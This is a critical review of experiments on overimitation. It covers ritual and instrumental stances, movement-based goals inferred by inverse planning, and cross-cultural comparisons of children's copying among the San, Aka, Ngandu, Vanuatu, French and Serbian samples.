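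Children in such experiments seldom lose much by copying, because either there is no reward or they get it whichever way they act. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a timed game in which every useless step used up some of the child's time. They gave 93 children aged four to six a clear tube marked with four lines and a box of black and white tokens. The children had one minute to fill the tube with tokens, won one sticker for each line they reached, and played three times.

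Some children watched an adult lay out tokens on the floor in three identical diamond shapes, alternating black and white and naming each colour. She then put the tokens into the tube one at a time. Other children watched her put the tokens straight into the tube, very slowly, counting them. She won a single sticker either way. The remaining children saw no demonstration. The table gives the average percentage of the demonstrated actions that children copied.

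| What the children saw | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Stickers won, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns on the floor | 66% | 56% | 48% | 5.87 |
| Slow filling | 46% | 27% | 23% | 10.13 |
| No demonstration | – | – | – | 10.35 |

The children who saw the patterns won about four and a half fewer stickers than those who saw nothing. The experimenter had checked that each child could say how many stickers each line was worth, so they knew the rules. None of the children who saw no demonstration laid tokens on the floor, so the patterns must have come from copying. Zhao and colleagues conclude that preschoolers are strongly motivated to learn rituals, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

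The loss is impressive, but slow filling is an odd comparison. The patterned demonstration included an extra procedure that a child could copy or leave out, while the slow one had hardly any extra steps, and a child might well think the adult was just slow. A better comparison would be a demonstration with as many extra steps that didn't look like a ritual, such as tipping the tokens into an untidy heap and picking them up again. If children copied the heap as often as the diamonds, the repetition and the pattern would not explain the copying.

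This also weakens Zhao and colleagues' argument against "copy all, refine later", which is that children who copy everything at first should have copied the slow demonstration too. But adding a step just in case is different from moving slowly just in case. The fall from 66% to 48% over the three turns is what "copy all, refine later" predicts. Zhao and colleagues had expected children to keep copying the ritual actions, and suggest that the children may have thought doing them once was enough.

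The experimenters deliberately left out talk of groups and customs, but they did say that the adult would show the child how to play the game, which invites a child to look for rules. On this reading, the children who laid out diamonds were trying to follow the rules at first, and cared less about them as they saw how many stickers they were missing.

#### What happens to the objects

Kapitány and Nielsen (2015) looked for an effect of ritual other than copying. People considered an object more special and desirable after seeing someone treat it in a causally opaque way than after seeing an action with an obvious physical purpose. A wish to please the demonstrator doesn't explain this as easily, since the onlooker is only judging an object. But handling something with unusual care may also suggest that it is valuable. A shop assistant who puts on white gloves to lift a watch makes it look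 expensive without performing a ritual. The finding would support the ritual stance more strongly if an equally careful action with a practical purpose didn't have the same effect.

### How two stances could produce tradition and invention

Jagiello and colleagues build these findings into what they call bifocal stance theory. They compare the learner to someone wearing bifocals, who can look into the distance at the goal or close up at the details. A learner who takes the instrumental stance attends to the result, so she may skip steps or find better ones, and techniques improve. Customs last because learners also take the ritual stance, attending to the details and their order.

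The theory includes a ritual stance because the instrumental stance alone doesn't explain why rituals have lasted for centuries. If people had only the instrumental stance, they would drop practices that produced no result, and those practices would gradually disappear, as the useless step would at the copying rates that Evans and colleagues measured. Jagiello and colleagues argue that rituals last because people who perform them gain acceptance and show which group they belong to. An arbitrary act can mark a group better than a useful one, because outsiders soon adopt anything useful. Demanding acts may also show commitment, because few people would go to so much trouble for a group they disliked.

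The theory allows for exceptions. People sometimes encourage innovation in ritual, as in Congolese spirit play, and they may copy a reliable technique unchanged for generations. Jagiello and colleagues also think one activity can combine ritual and instrumental elements. They cite the anthropologist Edmund Leach's description of Kachin gardening in highland Burma, where practical work alternates with "aesthetic frills" that identify the gardener as a Kachin. They claim only that, other things being equal, people copy more accurately in the ritual stance.

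Even if that is right, the measured difference in accuracy can't explain traditions that last for centuries. Suppose children passed on Watson-Jones and colleagues' sequence in a chain, each learning from the one before, and every element had the same chance of surviving each step. The conventional version, copied at 5.17 elements out of seven (74%), would keep only 0.74⁵, or about 22%, of its elements after five children. The other version, copied at 3.56 out of seven (51%), would keep about 3%. Real congregations see their rituals many times, performed by many people. They may also correct anyone who gets a step wrong, and objecting to omissions could do as much to preserve a ritual as careful copying.

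It is also unclear whether the stances involve deliberate reasoning or operate automatically. Jagiello and colleagues imagine a boy watching a woman cross herself in church. He might wonder what the gesture is for and whether people expect it of him. Or he might have learned that adults tend to approve when he copies such gestures exactly, without having any idea of a convention. They suggest comparing the reasons people give for copying with the cues that influenced them, and testing whether a demanding memory task disrupts switching between stances. If switching is automatic, the children in Herrmann and colleagues' study may have made up their reasons afterwards.

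#### Does it need two stances?

Several commentators argue that one process would be enough. Zentall points out that belonging to a group is itself a reward, so acting to gain it is also instrumental. Jagiello and colleagues reply that by "instrumental" they mean reaching a goal through a physical chain of causes. This settles the use of the word, but Zentall's point still matters because an action that has no effect on a box may still achieve what the person wanted.

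Altınok and colleagues, who develop the theory of natural pedagogy, think that learners mainly need to know which parts of an action the demonstrator considers relevant. If a man takes off his hat in hot weather, he is plainly cooling his head. If he takes it off in a cool temple, a child can't see the purpose, but she can infer from a meaningful look he gives her that the act is worth learning, without first choosing a stance. Jagiello and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why exclusion increases copying when the demonstrator communicates equally in all conditions. Their theory predicts that excluded children will copy more from an adult who ignores them than included children will from an adult who addresses them. Testing this would be useful because the two theories clearly differ here.

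Dubourg, Fitouchi and Baumard argue that many conventions are less arbitrary than they look. They cite Nichols (2002), who studied manners recommended in Renaissance etiquette books and found that rules against disgusting behaviour, such as spitting, were more likely to survive than other rules. If people copied etiquette only to belong, the content of the rules shouldn't have mattered. Jagiello and colleagues answer that deliberately changing a rule is not social learning. That is a fair reply to another of the commentators' examples, in which football authorities changed the rules of the game. It is less convincing for table manners, because Nichols's finding concerns which rules people kept passing down, whether or not anyone had decided to change them.

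### Making it rain

Magic is hard to classify because it has a goal but no scientifically accepted mechanism. Jagiello and colleagues call such practices quasi-instrumental. On their account, a person who says a spell to bring rain does want rain, but she doesn't expect to learn why one spell works and another doesn't, and she says the words correctly because that is how people say them.

In *The ritual stance does not apply to magic in general*, Hong objects that the ritual stance misdescribes what most practitioners of magic are doing. His main example is rainmaking in ancient China. Scholars had detailed theories of why particular actions should bring rain and used them to design methods, somewhat as engineers might. One method, based on ideas about yin and yang, was to close a town's southern gates and open the northern ones. People also experimented with different methods, as bifocal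 stance theory predicts they would when taking the instrumental stance.

Ordinary townspeople may not have known the theory, but Hong doesn't think this made the act a ritual for them. Few people today know how a remote control works, yet nobody calls pressing the button a ritual. People assume an expert could explain it. Hong also doubts that involving a spirit makes an action inexplicable. Asking a god for rain is much like asking a powerful person for a favour, and worshippers can bribe or threaten the god, or sacrifice a different animal if the usual one isn't available.

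Jagiello and colleagues reply that a few examples can't show how people usually regard most magic, and that finding out would require counting cases. They also say they never excluded an instrumental reading. Whether an action looks resolvable depends on the learner, so one person may treat a rain ceremony as a technique and another as a tradition. They also separate the reason people give for a practice from the reason it survives. A gardener may sing to make her flowers grow, but the song can't have survived for that reason, because it doesn't work. They suggest it survived because learning it accurately and singing it as others did helped people belong.

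The request for a count is fair, but their own account of magic is not entirely consistent. In the original article, they use magic as an example of opacity that learners see as resolvable in principle, which leads to "copy all, correct later". In the reply to critics, they define it by opacity that learners assume is irresolvable, and assign it to the ritual stance. If magic can belong to either stance, researchers need to find out what a particular group believes before they observe how faithfully its members copy. Otherwise they could attribute faithful copying to the ritual stance and experimentation to the instrumental one, and no result could count against the theory.

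People may also copy a technique faithfully because they believe it works. A pharmacist measures doses carefully because mistakes are dangerous, and someone who thinks a spell fails if she mispronounces a word has the same kind of reason to be careful. Faithful copying is therefore not a reliable sign of the ritual stance.

Jagiello and colleagues make one testable prediction about magic. A practice should change more when outsiders adopt it than when group members pass it on, because outsiders care about the goal, not the group's identity. A test would have to give outsiders and insiders equal chances to watch the practice, since people also make more mistakes with things they have seen only once.

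### Is a ritual more than a norm?

The ritual stance overlaps so much with norm learning that it may not be a separate explanation of overimitation. Whitehouse has also called it the "normative stance". Herrmann and colleagues treat "ritual" and "conventional" as equivalent, and Jagiello and colleagues' examples include greetings, dress codes and driving on the left, which are all norms by Hoehl and colleagues' definition. If the ritual stance is just norm learning, a child who interprets the taps on a box as a ritual has learned a norm whose physical purpose she can't see.

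Following a norm isn't quite the same as taking the ritual stance. Many norms have a physical reason that everyone knows. Builders must wear hard hats, for example, and nobody needs a ritual stance to understand why. No physical fact makes driving on the left better than driving on the right, but the purpose of having a rule is obvious, and nothing important would be lost if every country agreed to switch sides. The Jain worshippers who said that the flower meant nothing could give no such purpose, and they presumably wouldn't have accepted a pebble instead just because everyone present had agreed to it.

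A child who sees a norm as a ritual could also believe that the reason for it is neither a physical effect nor a purpose that the participants could serve in some other way. The experiments so far don't test for this belief. Synchrony, an unchanged final state and the words "She always does it this way" all suggest that there is a correct way to act, and believing that is enough for a child to copy faithfully.

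A better experiment would first make the convention explicit to all the children. An adult could tell them that people in her town always do a certain action before they open a box. For some children, the action would be a plain convention with an obvious social purpose, such as turning over a card to show whose turn it is. For others, it would be a repeated sequence of gestures that had no stated purpose and returned everything to its starting place. The two actions would have to be equally long, careful and easy to remember. Both groups should copy the action and protest when a puppet leaves it out, which would confirm that they had learned a norm.

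The puppet could then propose a replacement, such as ringing a bell, and everyone in the game could agree. Children who had learned a plain convention should accept the bell if it showed whose turn it was just as well. If the gestures had led children to see the action as a ritual, they should be more likely to say that the new way was wrong, or that it was no longer the same activity. The experimenter could also test whether they remembered the gestures in more detail and thought the box more special, as Kapitány and Nielsen's results suggest they might. A third group would need to see a plain, unrepeated action that also had no stated purpose, to rule out the missing purpose as the cause of any difference. If those children resisted the bell as strongly as the ritual group, the gestures would have added nothing to the effect of leaving the purpose unstated.

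## When the movement itself is taken to be the goal

An onlooker who can't see the purpose of an action can explain it without assuming there is a custom behind it. If a man hops along an empty pavement, the simplest conclusion may be that he wants to hop. Hopping would then be a movement-based goal, where the goal is to perform the movements themselves. A child who watches an adult poke a rod into the top of a clear box containing a sticker might similarly conclude that the adult wanted to poke the rod in as well as get the sticker out.

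### Working back from actions to goals

Somebody who makes a plan starts with a goal and looks for actions that will achieve it. An onlooker has the reverse problem, because she has seen the actions and has to work out the goal. In inverse planning, she does this by asking which goal would make the actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people solve the problem by Bayesian inference. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, a paper on computer animation, state the rule as

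*P*(goal | action) ∝ *P*(action | goal) × *P*(goal).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The onlooker multiplies the two terms on the right for each goal she can think of, then scales the results so they add up to one. *P*(goal), the prior probability, is how likely the goal seemed before the person did anything. *P*(action | goal) is how likely a person with that goal would be to act this way. She can estimate this by imagining how such a person would plan, since people are more likely to choose actions that serve their goals well. In Chandra and colleagues' example, a baby who moves south probably wants the candy but might want the cupcake. Moving west would make it much clearer that the baby wanted the cupcake.

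Some actions, such as dancing alone, aren't an efficient way to reach any object or place. Schachner and Carey (2013) argued in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions* that people can explain these actions by inferring that the movement itself is the goal. But every action perfectly fits the goal of making exactly those movements. A woman who walks seven steps to the fridge might want milk, or she might just want to take those seven steps. Onlookers prefer the first explanation, and the theory has to account for this.

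Schachner and Carey answer that there are too many movement-based goals for any one of them to be likely. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 10% chance that the woman is moving just to move. The onlooker has to divide that 10% among all the paths and patterns the woman could have chosen, which leaves almost nothing for these seven steps. Getting something from the fridge is a common goal, and it makes this path likely.

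They compare this to a computer that prints either only even numbers or only powers of two. If it prints 16 and 64, both rules fit, but powers of two seems the better guess. Suppose the computer picks at random from the numbers 2 to 100, which include fifty even numbers and six powers of two. The chance of printing 16 and then 64 is 1 in 2,500 if it picks from the even numbers, but 1 in 36 if it picks from the powers of two. Similarly, "she just wants to move" allows any movement, so seeing one particular movement gives it very little support.

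Schachner and Carey mention both the low prior probability of each movement-based goal and the vagueness of the whole class. These describe the same penalty, so an onlooker should count it only once. Under either description, she should infer a movement-based goal only if the action is clearly intentional and no external goal, such as getting an object or reaching a place, explains it well.

### Identical movements with and without a purpose

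To test this, Schachner and Carey showed 128 American adults a cartoon character who jumped, slid left, tilted and slid back, then did the same to the right and again to the left. Twenty-six participants saw him between a yellow box and a purple box, with coloured balls overhead, and his movements put each ball into the matching box. The other 102 saw him make the same movements in an empty space.

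When the researchers asked what Tim's intention was, all 26 participants who had seen the balls said he was sorting them. Of the 102 who had seen the empty space, 50 named the movements, with answers such as "to jump, and then slide". Thirty-three gave an external goal, such as seeing over something or reaching for an object the participants couldn't see, and seven of these also named the movements. Only two said he had no intention.

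The participants then saw what Tim did next and said whether they had expected it. One yellow ball remained, so sorting it would take him left, while continuing the pattern would take him right. Almost everyone who had seen the balls expected him to go left. Among those who had seen the empty space, 43 had named only a movement-based goal, and 36 of them expected the pattern to continue. Another 26 had named only an external goal, and 15 of them expected the same.

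Schachner and Carey take this as evidence that participants used the goal they had inferred to predict Tim's next move. But participants who noticed that the movements alternated between left and right may have been more likely both to describe the movements and to expect them to continue. Many answers that counted as movement-based, such as "to jump" or "to move around", give no reason to expect a move to the right.

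Participants may also have described the movements only because they had nothing better to say. In a second experiment with 62 adults, 30 saw Tim follow the same path while asleep, pushed by a machine. None of them named the movements as his intention, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself and judged the movement intentional. However, the sleeping version offered another easy answer, and 27 of those who saw it said that he intended to sleep.

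The researchers also asked what Tim was keeping secret. None of the 60 participants said the movements were his secret, and 42 said that they didn't know or that he had no secret. This is a weak check, because Tim had made the movements in full view. It shows that people don't describe movements in answer to every puzzling question, but they might still do so when the description sounds like a reasonable answer.

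A third experiment tested whether people infer a movement-based goal because an action is inefficient or because it leaves everything as it was, which some researchers think triggers the ritual stance. Tim held a star and stood some way from a box with a star on it. He jumped twice towards the box, and in four of the five versions he then jumped back and forth. Of the 154 adults, 150 judged his actions intentional. The table shows how many of these 150, 30 for each version, named each kind of goal. Some named both.

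| Tim's jumps | Did he end where he began? | Movement-based goal | External goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the box | No | 0 | 28 |
| Towards, away | Yes | 10 | 12 |
| Towards, away, towards | No | 12 | 15 |
| Towards, away, towards, away | Yes | 13 | 16 |
| Towards, away, towards, away, towards | No | 10 | 14 |

People inferred a movement-based goal at similar rates whenever Tim turned back. If they had inferred it because nothing had changed, they should have done so mainly when he ended where he began. More repetition didn't clearly increase the rate. Schachner and Carey conclude that inefficiency matters most, because jumping away from a box is a poor way to reach it.

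But most participants did not take the movements to be the goal, even when they were inefficient. External goals were more common in every version. Some participants said that Tim was teasing the box, or that he wanted to put the star in it but got scared. People can often explain an inefficient action by hesitation, fear or mischief, which a simple calculation of the shortest path leaves out.

### What a dancer is trying to do, and why

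We can know that somebody is trying to make certain movements without knowing what she ultimately wants. Schachner and Carey describe goals as a hierarchy, in which a person reaches for the coffee maker to get coffee, and gets coffee in order to be happy. They put movement-based goals near the bottom, at the same level as reaching for an object.

A professional dancer is trying to perform particular steps, and a wish to cross the stage wouldn't explain them. If she dances only for pay, the steps are a means of earning money. If she dances alone because she loves it, dancing may be a final end, something she values for itself. Her low-level goal, to perform the steps, can be the same in both cases. A patient who raises her arm ten times for a physiotherapist also has a movement-based goal, but she might gladly give up the exercise if her shoulder healed without it.

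Schachner and Carey write that such movements are "an end in themselves", but their experiments concern only the low-level goal. Some participants instead named higher-level goals, saying that Tim was dancing, exercising, entertaining himself or performing a ritual. The researchers suggest that people pursue these higher-level goals through movement-based ones.

This hierarchy is also compatible with the other explanations of overimitation. A child may think the adult is trying to poke the rod into the box and that she is doing so because it is a rule, or because it is fun. The movement-based goal explains what the adult is trying to do, but not why she is doing it.

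### Overimitation as a kind of emulation

An emulator normally ignores the steps, but if the steps are part of the result, a child has to copy them to emulate the demonstrator. Schachner and Carey therefore propose that some overimitation is ordinary emulation of a movement-based goal. In their account, the child thinks the adult had two goals, making certain movements and opening the box, and she pursues both without being mistaken about the box or copying blindly.

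If this is right, adults should overimitate too, and they do. People should also copy movements more exactly when no external goal explains them. Schachner and Carey cite earlier experiments that fit this prediction. In one, infants watched an adult make a toy mouse hop across a table. They copied the hopping much more often when the mouse went to a bare spot than when it went into a toy house at the same spot. In other experiments, children who saw an adult grasp her ear usually grasped the ear on the same side, but often with the other arm. They copied her exact movement more often if she grasped the air beside her ear.

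These results were already known, so they show that the account can explain existing findings but don't test a new prediction. Schachner and Carey's own participants were adults who judged cartoons and were not asked to copy anything.

#### Hopping coins

March, Rigby Dames and colleagues (2020), in *The role of context in “overimitation”*, tested the proposal with children aged two to five. An adult showed each child several actions, each with an unusual style of movement. In one task, she made coins hop across a table, either to a box, where she slotted them in, or to an unmarked spot. In another, she crossed her arms and either rubbed her shoulders or made the same motion without touching them. The researchers separately recorded whether the child copied the style, such as the hopping, and whether the child produced the same end state.

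Their second experiment always ended with an external result, such as coins in the box. But the adult first made the coins hop either to plates of matching colours, as if sorting them, or to unmarked spots out of the way. The third experiment used the same objects in both conditions. The coins hopped either straight to the box or to an unmarked spot first. These are the average scores for copying the style, out of two:

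| Experiment | Movement served an external goal | Movement served none, or served it inefficiently |
|---|---|---|
| Results present or absent (30 children) | 0.87 | 1.53 |
| Sorting or a pointless detour (58 children) | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Direct route or a pointless detour (36 children) | 1.18 | 1.52 |

The children copied the style more when it seemed to have no other purpose. The third experiment makes it harder to argue that extra objects had distracted them, although its difference was smaller and only just significant (p = 0.045). The children copied end states about equally often in most comparisons, so they don't seem to have paid more attention to everything when an action was pointless.

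Caution is warranted because the adult who performed the actions also scored the children's copying, so she knew which version each child had seen. The third experiment was the only one in which a second observer scored some of the children. There was also no baseline group.

The style of a movement differs from an irrelevant action. In the second experiment, taking the coins to an unmarked spot before putting them in the box was closer to the useless poke than the hopping was. But children copied this step about as often when the adult was sorting coins onto plates as when the detour had no purpose. The lack of purpose affected how closely they copied the hopping, but did not clearly affect whether they made the detour.

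March and colleagues also inferred the children's beliefs about goals from how they copied. They suggest a better test, modelled on Schachner and Carey's, in which children predict what an adult will do next. Children who think hopping is the goal should expect more hopping, even when they don't have to copy it themselves.

#### When a movement has no purpose but children ignore it

Children in the puzzle-box experiments copied clapping before opening a box far less than pressing a useless button. If the absence of an external purpose were enough, clapping should have been especially easy to recognize as a movement-based goal. March and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't predict this result. Lyons and colleagues' experiment with the Cage raises a similar problem, because most children who copied the useless turn used an easier grip than the adult did. They seem to have been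 reproducing what happened to the object, not the adult's exact movements.

A child may also understand someone's goal without adopting it. March and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins in which 4-year-olds copied irrelevant actions more when the demonstrator invited them to play than when another person wanted a toy out of the box. The children may have thought the demonstrator had the same movement-based goal in both cases, but cared about it only in the game. So the account needs to explain why children choose to adopt the goal, perhaps because they want to join in or think they ought to.

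A movement without a physical purpose may also communicate something. In *Unpacking the Ontogeny of Gesture Understanding*, Wakefield, Novack and Goldin-Meadow (2017) asked 339 children aged four to nine, and 50 adults, to describe an actor's hand movements. The actor moved objects, moved her hands near objects without touching them, or moved her hands with no objects present. According to March and colleagues, children were more likely to describe the movement itself as the goal when there were no objects. But older children were better at recognizing empty-handed movements as gestures that represent something. An older child who sees an adult tap a lid might therefore think the adult is pretending to knock, rather than simply wanting to tap.

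#### Infants watching a hand

Schachner and Carey also speculated that infants might understand movement-based goals before external ones. Young infants can kick and wave before they can reliably grasp things, so they might expect other people to move just for the sake of moving.

Later research doesn't settle the question. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* reports that infants don't typically treat a reach towards empty space as goal-directed, even when they see it repeatedly. This is evidence against the idea that they readily see a movement as a goal. But *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* points out that when somebody deliberately places the back of her hand on an object, infants may see no goal or a goal other than the object.

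In experiments by Ganglmayer (2019), infants anticipated that an agent would follow the same path rather than take a new path to the same goal. They may have thought the path was the goal, but they could also have expected the familiar movement without thinking about goals. These infants were about a year old, whereas Schachner and Carey's speculation was mainly about infants under six months.

### Seeing a purpose instead of inferring it

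Froese and Leavens (2014), in *The direct perception hypothesis*, argue that we usually see directly what someone is trying to do, rather than inferring it from their movements, and overlook the physical details. When a friend speaks, for example, we notice what she means more than the sounds she makes, but we notice the sounds if she speaks a language we don't know. They compare meaning and physical detail to figure and ground in a picture, where focusing on one pushes the other into the background.

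On this view, children can see that the useless steps are deliberate but not what they are for, so they pay attention to the movements themselves and copy them closely. Froese and Leavens think this helps children learn customs and languages, whose forms are often arbitrary. An intentional action that makes no sense to a child is probably a convention she doesn't know yet. Children copy the useless steps in puzzle-box experiments because those steps look like conventions, even though they aren't.

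Both accounts predict that people will copy more closely when they can't see an external purpose. In Schachner and Carey's account, the copier has concluded that the movement is the goal, whereas in Froese and Leavens's she may still have no idea what the action is for. The answers about Tim seem to favour Schachner and Carey, because very few participants said that he had no intention or that they didn't know what it was. But the researchers had asked them to state an intention, and they may have named the movements because those stood out.

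*Goal uncertainty biases memory for observed actions* describes an experiment on whether seeing a purpose makes movements harder to reproduce. Participants watched a cursor follow a curved path to a target, then tried to reproduce the path. They made it more efficient when there had been two possible targets than when there had been one. The researchers had expected the movement to look like a choice with two targets and like a demonstration with one. The result fits Froese and Leavens's idea that attention to a purpose leaves less attention for detail. It also fits the idea of movement-based goals, because someone watching a demonstration may think the path itself is the goal.

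An experiment could separate the accounts by revealing the purpose only after the demonstration. Children could watch an adult make coins hop to unmarked spots, then learn that she was practising where to put plates. If the details stand out because the action seems to make no sense, the children should still remember them well. If children copy the hopping because they think it is the goal, they should copy it less once they learn the purpose, even if they remember it. Testing memory separately from copying would show this difference.

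Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as inference. A Bayesian model can describe which goal people will attribute to someone even if they don't consciously compare several. A fast, unconscious calculation might feel the same as seeing what somebody wants.

Froese and Leavens make a distinctive prediction, that people should copy less closely as their culture's practices become familiar, with age as one measure of familiarity. This fits poorly with much of the evidence on overimitation. They themselves cite research in which 5-year-olds overimitated more consistently than 3-year-olds. Older children also copied movement styles more in two of March and colleagues' three experiments, and Schachner and Carey cite evidence that adults overimitate at least as much as children. Froese and Leavens could reply that a puzzle box is unfamiliar at any age, but that would make age a poor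 measure of familiarity in these experiments. A fair test would compare people who know a particular practice with people of the same age who don't.

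## How overimitation varies across cultures and ages

What people find familiar depends on where they grow up and on their age. Most participants in the experiments described so far came from Europe, North America or Australia, where adults at nurseries and schools often show children how to do something and then ask them to do it the same way. A child who has had few such lessons may see less reason to copy a useless step.

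### What the explanations predict

In some societies adults seldom stop to demonstrate things, and children learn mostly by watching, joining in and trying things out. If automatic causal encoding is right, children should overimitate there too, because the hypothesis is about intentional acts, whether or not they are being taught. Even if teaching cues are a precondition, an experimenter who says "Watch me" supplies them. Natural pedagogy makes a similar prediction, since its proponents think babies respond to such cues long before starting school.

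The Bayesian account allows for more variation, because a demonstration is more persuasive if the child thinks the adult is teaching. A child who has rarely had lessons may not realize that the adult is teaching, and so may infer less from the same demonstration.

The social explanations allow for variation too, because societies differ in whom children want to please and in how much adults value obedience. Every society has norms and rituals, so children everywhere should be able to learn that a useless step is part of doing something properly. But if nobody has ever shown them how to play with a new toy, they may not suspect that it comes with rules. They may also see that an adult wants to make certain movements without thinking they should copy them.

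A low rate of overimitation in a society where children have little experience of teaching would be hard to explain by automatic causal encoding, but most of the other accounts could explain it easily. A high rate would show that children don't need much experience of teaching to overimitate, but it wouldn't help much in choosing between the accounts.

### Brisbane, the Kalahari and northern Australia

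Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), in *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition*, compared children in Brisbane with children from San communities in southern Africa. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Copycats and Culture*, they expected overimitation to be a Western habit because researchers had seen it only in affluent cities and because parents in many indigenous cultures instruct their children less explicitly.

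San children aged 2 to 13 overimitated much as Brisbane children did. Neither the testing environment nor the child's familiarity with the demonstrator made a difference, and some San children copied a member of their own community about as much as they copied a Western adult.

Nielsen, Mushin and colleagues (2014), in *Where Culture Takes Hold*, extended the comparison to Aboriginal children from Yanyuwa and Garrwa communities in Australia's Northern Territory. The study also included 83 urban Australian and 64 San children. All the children were 3 to 6 years old, and the researchers again found little difference between the groups.

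These results count against the idea that children overimitate because their parents instruct them explicitly. They are weaker evidence about societies with little Western influence. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, point out that both the San and the Aboriginal communities had been in close contact with Western society for decades, which had greatly changed how they lived.

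### The Aka and the Ngandu

Berl and Hewlett worked in the Central African Republic with the Aka, who hunt and gather in the rainforest and live in mobile camps of 25 to 35 people, and the neighbouring Ngandu, who farm and have schools. They tested 28 Aka and 29 Ngandu children aged four to seven, and 14 Aka adults.

About a third of each group saw no demonstration. The others watched a man from their own community, whom they knew slightly. He said "Watch me", tapped both sides of a clear box, slid open a door at the top and tapped the barrier underneath. Then he opened the front door and took out a piece of bubble gum. After three demonstrations he said "Your turn" and stayed beside the participant.

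The table shows how many of those who got the gum used emulation, meaning they left out every irrelevant action they had seen. Berl and Hewlett took the British figures from earlier experiments with similar boxes.

| Group | Average age in years | Successful participants who emulated |
|---|---|---|
| Aka children | 5.4 | 60% |
| Ngandu children | 5.4 | 15% |
| Aka adults | 28 | 11% |
| British toddlers | 1.9 | 67% |
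| British toddlers | 2.5 | 50% |
| British children | 3.6 | 0% |
| British children | 5.4 | 0% |

The scoring differed slightly. The British researchers classified each child by the approach she mostly used, while an Aka child counted as an imitator after copying a single action. This should have increased the number of Aka children classified as imitators, so it can't explain why so many of them emulated.

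Six of the fifteen Aka children who got the gum copied at least one irrelevant action, so Hoehl and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the Aka children as showing almost no overimitation.

The difference between the Aka and Ngandu children is also fragile. Nine of fifteen successful Aka children emulated, compared with two of thirteen Ngandu children. If one of those nine had copied a single tap, the difference would not have been significant on the same statistical test (p = 0.055 instead of 0.024). The two groups of children did not differ significantly in how many irrelevant actions they performed. They did differ in the share of insertions that went into the useless top hole, but watching the demonstration had no detectable effect on that share. Only 13 people in the baseline groups touched the box, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

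The difference between Aka children and adults is somewhat more convincing. The adults performed more irrelevant actions and followed the demonstrated order more closely, though only ten adults saw the demonstration.

Berl and Hewlett suggest that Aka values may explain why Aka children copied so little. The Aka treat one another as equals and let people do as they wish, whereas the Ngandu stress respect for elders and people of high status. The researchers first trained a Ngandu man to demonstrate the box to the Aka, but many of the children, especially the girls, declined to take part out of deference to him. They saw the Aka man who replaced him as an equal, so they may have had less reason to copy him. Berl and Hewlett also suggest that Aka children mostly handle objects whose workings are easy to see, and so have less need to copy every action than children with modern toys.

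Neither suggestion easily explains why nearly all the Aka adults copied, since they presumably shared these values and grew up with similar objects. The adults may have had more experience of outsiders than the children, or may have thought the researchers wanted a careful performance.

*Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development* (2026) describes a broader pattern of children overimitating much less in subsistence communities that put little emphasis on formal schooling. It cites Berl and Hewlett's experiment and one by Stengelin and colleagues (2019), who tested children in three societies and reported that being observed increased overimitation in all three. Schooling is a plausible explanation, but its effect is hard to isolate because the Ngandu differ from the Aka in their schools, their farming and their attitude to authority, any of which could affect how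 much children copy.

### The United States and Vanuatu

Results from Vanuatu make it harder to generalize about subsistence societies. Clegg and Legare (2016), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Children’s Imitative Flexibility*, tested 142 children aged six to eight in the United States and in a subsistence-based community in the Pacific island country of Vanuatu. In both places, the children copied more faithfully when the task was conventional than when it was instrumental. But Hoehl and colleagues report that the children in Vanuatu copied more than the American children on the instrumental task. Aka children, by contrast, copied less than Western children.

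Parents' attitudes may be part of the reason. Hoehl and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which parents in Vanuatu were more likely than American parents to see conforming as intelligent and good behaviour. However, a later study of how children and adolescents judge people who conform had different results.

Researchers also can't assume that adults in a subsistence society don't teach. In *Teaching Through Collaboration*, Clegg, Wen and colleagues observed 125 caregivers from the United States and Vanuatu as they solved a problem with their 3- to 8-year-old children. The caregivers taught in a variety of verbal and non-verbal ways. To find out whether teaching leads children to overimitate, researchers need to measure how adults teach in each community.

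### Boys and girls in France and Serbia

*Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (Frick, Clément and Gruber, 2017) compared French city children with children from a small town and a village in Serbia, where families were generally poorer. This was an earlier version of the pipe-cleaner experiment described in the section on causal belief. The 208 children, aged five to twelve, first tried to get a small toy out of a bottle on their own. Those who failed then watched an adult bend a pipe-cleaner into a hook. For 80 of them, the adult first laid a string in a circle around the bottle.

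Only 22 of the 80 children copied the circle. The rate was almost the same in France (28%) and Serbia (27%), but boys and girls differed sharply in both countries.

| Country | Boys who copied the circle | Girls who copied the circle |
|---|---|---|
| France | 8 of 18 (44%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Serbia | 9 of 20 (45%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

The French children watched a man and the Serbian children watched women, so the children don't seem to have been following a demonstrator of their own sex. Frick and colleagues suggest that boys were more interested in the objects as possible tools. Only one of the 61 children who saw the hook without the circle touched the string, so interest in the string can't fully explain the result. But the demonstration may have drawn attention to the string, and boys may have been more inclined to pick it up.

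Frick and colleagues had not predicted the sex difference, and they found no earlier study that clearly showed one. About 60% of the studies they reviewed didn't mention sex in their results, so researchers may have overlooked a difference. But Berl and Hewlett looked for one and found none. Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) also found none in *Optimizing imitation*, a study of American preschoolers. The difference Frick and colleagues found may be specific to tasks with several loose objects, or to children who have just failed. It may also be due to chance, since the comparison depends on only 22 children who copied.

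### What "universal" could mean

Nielsen and colleagues have called overimitation a "universal human trait". This could mean that in every society some people overimitate, that people overimitate equally often, or that they do it for the same reasons.

The evidence suggests that people overimitate everywhere, but it is limited. Hoehl and colleagues report that every cross-cultural study up to 2019 found at least some overimitation, including among children in Japan and Chinese American children. Even the Aka results fit this claim. But researchers have tested only a handful of the world's societies, and have seldom tested those with the least schooling.

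It is much harder to defend the claim that overimitation is equally frequent across societies. If the results from the Aka and Vanuatu hold up, the rate differs between societies even when the task is the same. The rate also differs a great deal between tasks, so a society has no single rate that researchers could compare with another's. Fewer than a third of the French and Serbian children copied the string, while the British children over three mostly copied the irrelevant actions on a clear box.

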